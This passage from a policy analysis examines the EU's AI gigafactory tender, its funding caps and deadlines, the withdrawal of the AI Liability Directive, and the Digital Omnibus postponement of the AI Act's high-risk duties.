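The plan has therefore grown by half since the speech, but the phase with firm EU funding covers only just over half the original number of chips. Some press reports missed this. For example, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that every site would have at least 100,000 chips, but that minimum applies only to the three large ones.

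The tender measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so a site with newer, faster chips can reach the target with fewer of them. In February 2025 the Commission promised about 100,000 chips of the latest generation. Taken literally, that would be considerably more computing power than 100,000 H100s. But the Commission also said this was about four times the size of an AI factory, which roughly fits 100,000 H100s.

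### Buying computing time in advance

In February 2025 the Commission intended to fund gigafactories through grants and equity stakes. The 2026 regulation lets EuroHPC either help pay for the computing equipment and own part of it for at least five years, or commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value. EuroHPC chose the second option.

Suppose the computing equipment for one of the large sites costs €3 billion. The 17% cap limits the EU's share to €510 million, and states must at least match that, bringing public money to at least €1.02 billion. (A medium-sized site could receive no more than €500 million from the EU.) At most €200 million of the EU's share would be firm, and the other €310 million would have to come from the next budget. The consortium would have to raise the full €3 billion, plus the cost of the buildings, because public authorities start paying only when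 the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. They spread the payments for the first phase over five years, so €200 million from the EU would amount to €40 million a year.

The cap also means that the €10 billion of public money is close to a theoretical maximum. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to buy about €29.4 billion of computing equipment, nearly all of the expected €30 billion. Spending on land, buildings or power connections does not count.

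Advance purchase protects taxpayers from paying for a gigafactory that never opens. It also gives the consortium a reliable customer, which should make it easier to borrow. But it provides no cash during construction, when the consortium has large costs and no income. The EU no longer risks losing an investment in a failed site, as it would have with a layered fund, but it could spend five years paying for computing time that has become cheaper elsewhere.

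Lockwood, who has followed the competing consortia, thinks gigafactories look "more like a public subsidy for private enterprise" than the public facilities the EU usually funds. In return, though, the regulation makes the EU's share of computing time free for public bodies and for innovation by small and fast-growing companies. EuroHPC may also give free time to European projects that build advanced open models. This free access is the part of the scheme closest to the shared access von der Leyen promised in Paris, but it covers only the time the EU buys, and the operator sells the rest commercially.

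### Postponed deadlines

EuroHPC originally wanted bids by 12 November 2026. By 22 October it had received none, and the deadline had moved to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is only weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. But it does show that the 76 expressions of interest involved little commitment.

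On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for the large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The regulation had required governments to commit their share before the call opened. At least part of the delay therefore came from governments, even though von der Leyen's plan relied on public money to give private investors confidence.

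Some governments were better prepared. In June the Spanish cabinet approved a €300 million payment to EuroHPC for gigafactories and quantum technology. *España refuerza la autonomía tecnológica de Europa* (2026), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, called this an indispensable condition for Spain to compete. Companies were also still announcing bids. On 16 November Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced the Nordic-Baltic bid, with sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and a fourth planned in Sweden.

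The bidding deadline for the large sites has passed, but it is not yet clear how many bids EuroHPC received. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. The medium-sized sites could easily miss that target, because 18 months from their new bidding deadline is August 2028, even without allowing time to choose the winners. Since the EU pays only for working sites, it will probably not pay for any gigafactory computing time before 2028, three years after the speech.

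### Who will use the gigafactories

By the time the tender opened, the Commission was presenting gigafactories mainly as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It warned in a report, quoted in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026), that relying on the largest cloud companies would "continue to expose data to third-country access". Yet the tender allows these companies, most of which are American, to become major customers of the gigafactories.

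Open Future, a European think tank, argues that the companies most able to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include those whose dominance it is meant to reduce. A consortium needs large, long-term customers to justify an investment of €4 billion or more, and few European organisations need that much computing power. Data centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because these contracts repay the investment faster. These companies would also have considerable freedom, since the tender exempts the services they sell from the gigafactory's general sovereignty conditions.

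EuroHPC anticipated some of this. Each consortium's lead company must be under European control, and the site's own operating data must stay in the EU. User screening covers all of the site's capacity, including any that an American company rents. Bidders must also plan to widen their customer base over time and to run European-controlled software within four years of opening.

These conditions give the EU fairly good control over the site itself but do less to reduce dependence on American cloud companies. A European hospital that rents computing power from one of them would depend on it just as much if the machines stood in a gigafactory. But the American companies' rent would go to a European-led operator, and some sites might never open without it. The result will depend on how much capacity American companies take and for how long, which the contracts should show.

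Most of the chips will be American. After the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia. The tender encourages but does not require bidders to introduce European-designed chips in the expansion phase.

Open Future's other objection is that the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need very large clusters of chips, and that building gigafactories steers Europe towards the kind of AI that needs them. The largest models have improved rapidly since the speech, which makes the bet look more reasonable than it did in early 2025, when DeepSeek had just raised hopes that good models could be built with less computing power. But this progress does not guarantee that the gigafactories' customers will be European.

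## Whether cutting red tape weakened the EU's AI rules

Von der Leyen's promise to "cut red tape" could have meant making the AI Act cheaper to follow, with clearer guidance and fewer overlapping laws, while protecting people as well as before. It could also have meant removing and postponing the Act's duties. The Commission calls its policy "simplification", while critics call much of it deregulation. By December 2026 there was evidence for both descriptions. The EU had kept most of the Act's duties, but it had postponed those for high-risk systems by a year or more, and some systems may now never have to meet them. It had also abandoned a proposal to help people harmed by AI claim compensation.

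### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

People who sue over harm usually have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. This is hard with AI because the company holds most of the evidence and even experts may struggle to explain what the system did. The directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, offered claimants access to evidence and a "presumption of causality", according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022).

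A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system once the claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty unless it proved otherwise, according to Nannini (2025) in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*. If the claimant showed a breach and a reasonably likely connection between it and what the AI system did, the court could also have presumed that the breach was the cause. The company could have rebutted this by proving a different cause, according to the Commission's explanation on EUbusiness.

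Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have simplified. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive now covers software, but it would not help a woman whose application a recruitment tool ranked low because of her ethnic origin. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

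Her claim might still have failed. The proposal excluded harm from human decisions that AI had only advised on, and recruiters often make the final choice. In written comments from October 2024, Belgium objected that this exclusion would greatly narrow the directive (the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024)). A Verfassungsblog post suggested that judges could have closed the loophole by asking how far the AI's advice had shaped the decision. Czechia pointed out that EU law already eases the burden of proof in some discrimination cases, so the directive might have added less in those cases than in others.

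### Why the Commission dropped it

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February, the day of the speech. An annex, *Anhänge zum Arbeitsprogramm der Kommission für 2025* (2025), listed the directive among 37 proposals to withdraw and gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement". As Commission president, von der Leyen very probably knew this when she spoke, but she did not mention it.

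The timing made the decision look like a concession to Vance, who had attacked excessive regulation that morning. Nannini thought it suggested a deliberate move towards American priorities. The speech itself can hardly have caused it, since the same annexes list 123 pending proposals and must have taken the Commission longer than an afternoon to prepare. Earlier American pressure could have influenced the decision. According to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*, Virkkunen denied that it had and said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by reducing bureaucracy.

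The proposal faced opposition well before the summit. In the October 2024 comments, Belgium called the system too complicated for the benefit it offered victims, and Czechia found it hard to judge, without experience of real cases, whether the rules were necessary. France said the directive might "do more harm than good", according to Nannini. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that Kosma Złotowski, who was handling the proposal for Parliament's internal market committee, called the directive's adoption "premature and unnecessary" in January 2025.

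But the talks had hardly had time to reach deadlock. Sasdelli writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that Parliament and the governments put off substantial work on the AI liability directive until they had finished the AI Act, and that the Commission sent them an updated text only in July 2024. Seven months later, the Commission decided to withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the directive through Parliament, had just published a timetable running into 2026. Nannini writes that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, was still defending the proposal in public on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it. Most likely, the Commission dropped the directive because its priorities had changed, and the governments' resistance made that easier.

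Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". He said it would leave European start-ups with "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems". Von der Leyen had just praised the AI Act for preventing such a patchwork. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the work programme, replied that the listed proposals had been stuck, some for many years. He added that Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep one by committing to serious work on it.

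In April Virkkunen gave members of Parliament a different defence. She said countries implement directives differently, so this one would not have produced uniform rules, and that the EU should fully apply the AI Act before proposing more. Her point about directives is correct, but it supports proposing a regulation instead, which binds every country in the same terms. Voss and Brando Benifei, another member of Parliament, had asked that month for new liability rules in the coming simplification package. They recalled that negotiators had left some safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. The package did not include the rules they requested.

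The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, though being on the February list had not made it inevitable. The final list, in the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), omits five of the original 37 proposals, including a 2008 directive on equal treatment that the Commission had described as blocked.

Since the directive never became law, dropping it cut no existing red tape. It would have applied only after AI had caused harm, so its withdrawal mainly reduced companies' risk of losing in court. Verfassungsblog concluded that the withdrawal affected victims more than businesses. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought differences between national laws usually had little effect on outcomes. If he is right, the withdrawal hurt victims only slightly, but it also did not make the rules simpler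 for companies.

### From "no pause" to a delay

For most of 2025 the Commission offered companies help with the AI Act and refused to delay it. The AI Continent Action Plan of April promised a service desk for companies and opened a consultation on simplifying the rules. CSIS noted that a leaked draft had mentioned an "opportunity to minimize the potential compliance burden", which the published plan softened to a "need to facilitate compliance". In March, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) had reported that some lawmakers who helped shape the Act were worried the EU would water it down under American pressure.

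That summer, the companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect, according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. Several governments also wanted a pause. On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that "there is no stop the clock" and "there is no pause" (Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025)).

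Regnier's full answer, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), was less absolute. He said the Commission could do very little about the deadlines because they were in a law it had to enforce. But the Commission can propose changes to a law, and he mentioned that a simplification package was coming later in the year. When a journalist said the technical standards that companies needed would not be final until the following summer, he replied that they would be ready "when they will be ready". In September another official again ruled out an "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025).

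On 19 November, four and a half months after Regnier's answer, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk duties until the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. This was narrower than a pause of the whole Act, so the Commission had not quite broken its word, but the proposal would still postpone the Act's next major stage.

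### What the Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in late April 2026, but disagreements about regulated products held them up, according to Mondaq. They reached a deal in May. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
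| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

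The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the law firm Cooley. The Omnibus also gave the office wider authority over systems that a company builds on its own model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

The new bans cover realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless the company has taken reasonable precautions. The bans clearly improve protection, but Parliament and the Council, not the Commission, added them in March 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been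 published* (2026).

Other changes eased the duties themselves. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. The definition of "safety component" is narrower, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance is less likely to count as high-risk. Mid-sized companies now get some of the simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines previously reserved for small ones. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, and the level of protection will depend on how well it does so.

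The Commission had wanted to go further by abolishing companies' duty to train staff and their duty to register systems in sensitive fields that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk. Registration lets regulators and the public see which companies have exempted themselves, so the Commission's simplification would have removed some protection. Parliament and the Council limited that loss by keeping both duties in a lighter form.

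### A recruitment tool under the new dates

A company that sells software for ranking job applications, for example, originally had until 2 August 2026 to meet the high-risk requirements, including data checks and provision for human oversight. It now has until 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* told businesses that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". That is largely true for a tool launched after the new deadline.

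A tool launched before the high-risk duties begin may never have to comply. The original Act already exempted high-risk systems on the market before that date, unless their design later changed significantly. The Omnibus postponed the date, so the exemption now covers another 16 months of products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the exemption applies to a whole type and model once a single unit is lawfully on the market. A company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years. But many companies will lose the exemption sooner, because they will have to redesign their products to keep up with advances in AI. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

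An applicant whom the tool rejects in early 2027 is worse off than she would have been under the original timetable. Discrimination law and the GDPR still protect her, but the AI Act does not yet require the company to have checked its data for bias, and regulators have no high-risk duties to enforce. The Omnibus allows the company, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as people's ethnic origin to look for bias, but does not require it to do so.

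The AI Liability Directive would probably not have solved her problem in 2027. Its presumption against makers of high-risk systems depended on a breach of the AI Act's duties for those systems, which will not apply until December. After that, the company will have to keep documentation that could support her claim, and public bodies that enforce discrimination law will be able to obtain it through the regulator. She will depend largely on national court rules to get it for her own lawsuit, whereas the directive would have given judges across the EU a common power to order disclosure.

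### Whether missing standards made the delay necessary

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The Act sets general requirements, such as adequate accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators expected, and regulators would have had no common benchmark. Some countries had not yet set up their regulators either. Enforcing the duties in August 2026 could have cost companies a great deal without protecting people consistently.

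The lack of standards justifies some delay, but not everything in the Omnibus. The EU could have postponed the duties without widening the exemption, by requiring tools launched during the delay to comply once it ended. The lack of standards also does not explain the weaker duty to train staff. The Commission was partly responsible for the problem. According to the regulation, the causes also included late guidance and late "common specifications", a substitute for standards that the Commission can adopt itself.

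The Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, so it fitted the argument about them more closely. But companies and the public would not have known the start date, and the Commission would have controlled it. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

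The regulation describes its changes as simplification "without reducing the level of protection". That is mostly accurate for the rules that will eventually apply to new systems, but wrong for the period of delay and for the systems that the longer exemption will cover.

### How far the speech was responsible

The EU might well have amended the Act without von der Leyen's speech. Draghi had criticised the Act five months earlier, companies and governments lobbied for a delay, and the standards would have been late anyway. American pressure may have contributed too, and Tech Policy Press asked whether the EU was adapting to new circumstances or capitulating to Trump. But CSIS suggested that the pressure might have slowed simplification in spring 2025, because the Commission may have wanted to save concessions for trade talks.

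The Commission's statements in 2025 also suggest that von der Leyen had no settled plan to postpone the high-risk duties. If she had decided on a delay by February, the Commission would have had little reason to rule one out so firmly in July. Regnier mentioned her Paris speech in his July answer, but he cited its promises to make Europe an "AI continent" and build gigafactories.

Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence of the Commission's direction than of the later law's causes. Her promise to cut red tape probably encouraged companies and governments to ask for more cuts, and made it harder for the Commission to refuse every request. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive was part of the same policy, but the speech cannot have caused it, because the Commission must have prepared the withdrawal before she spoke.
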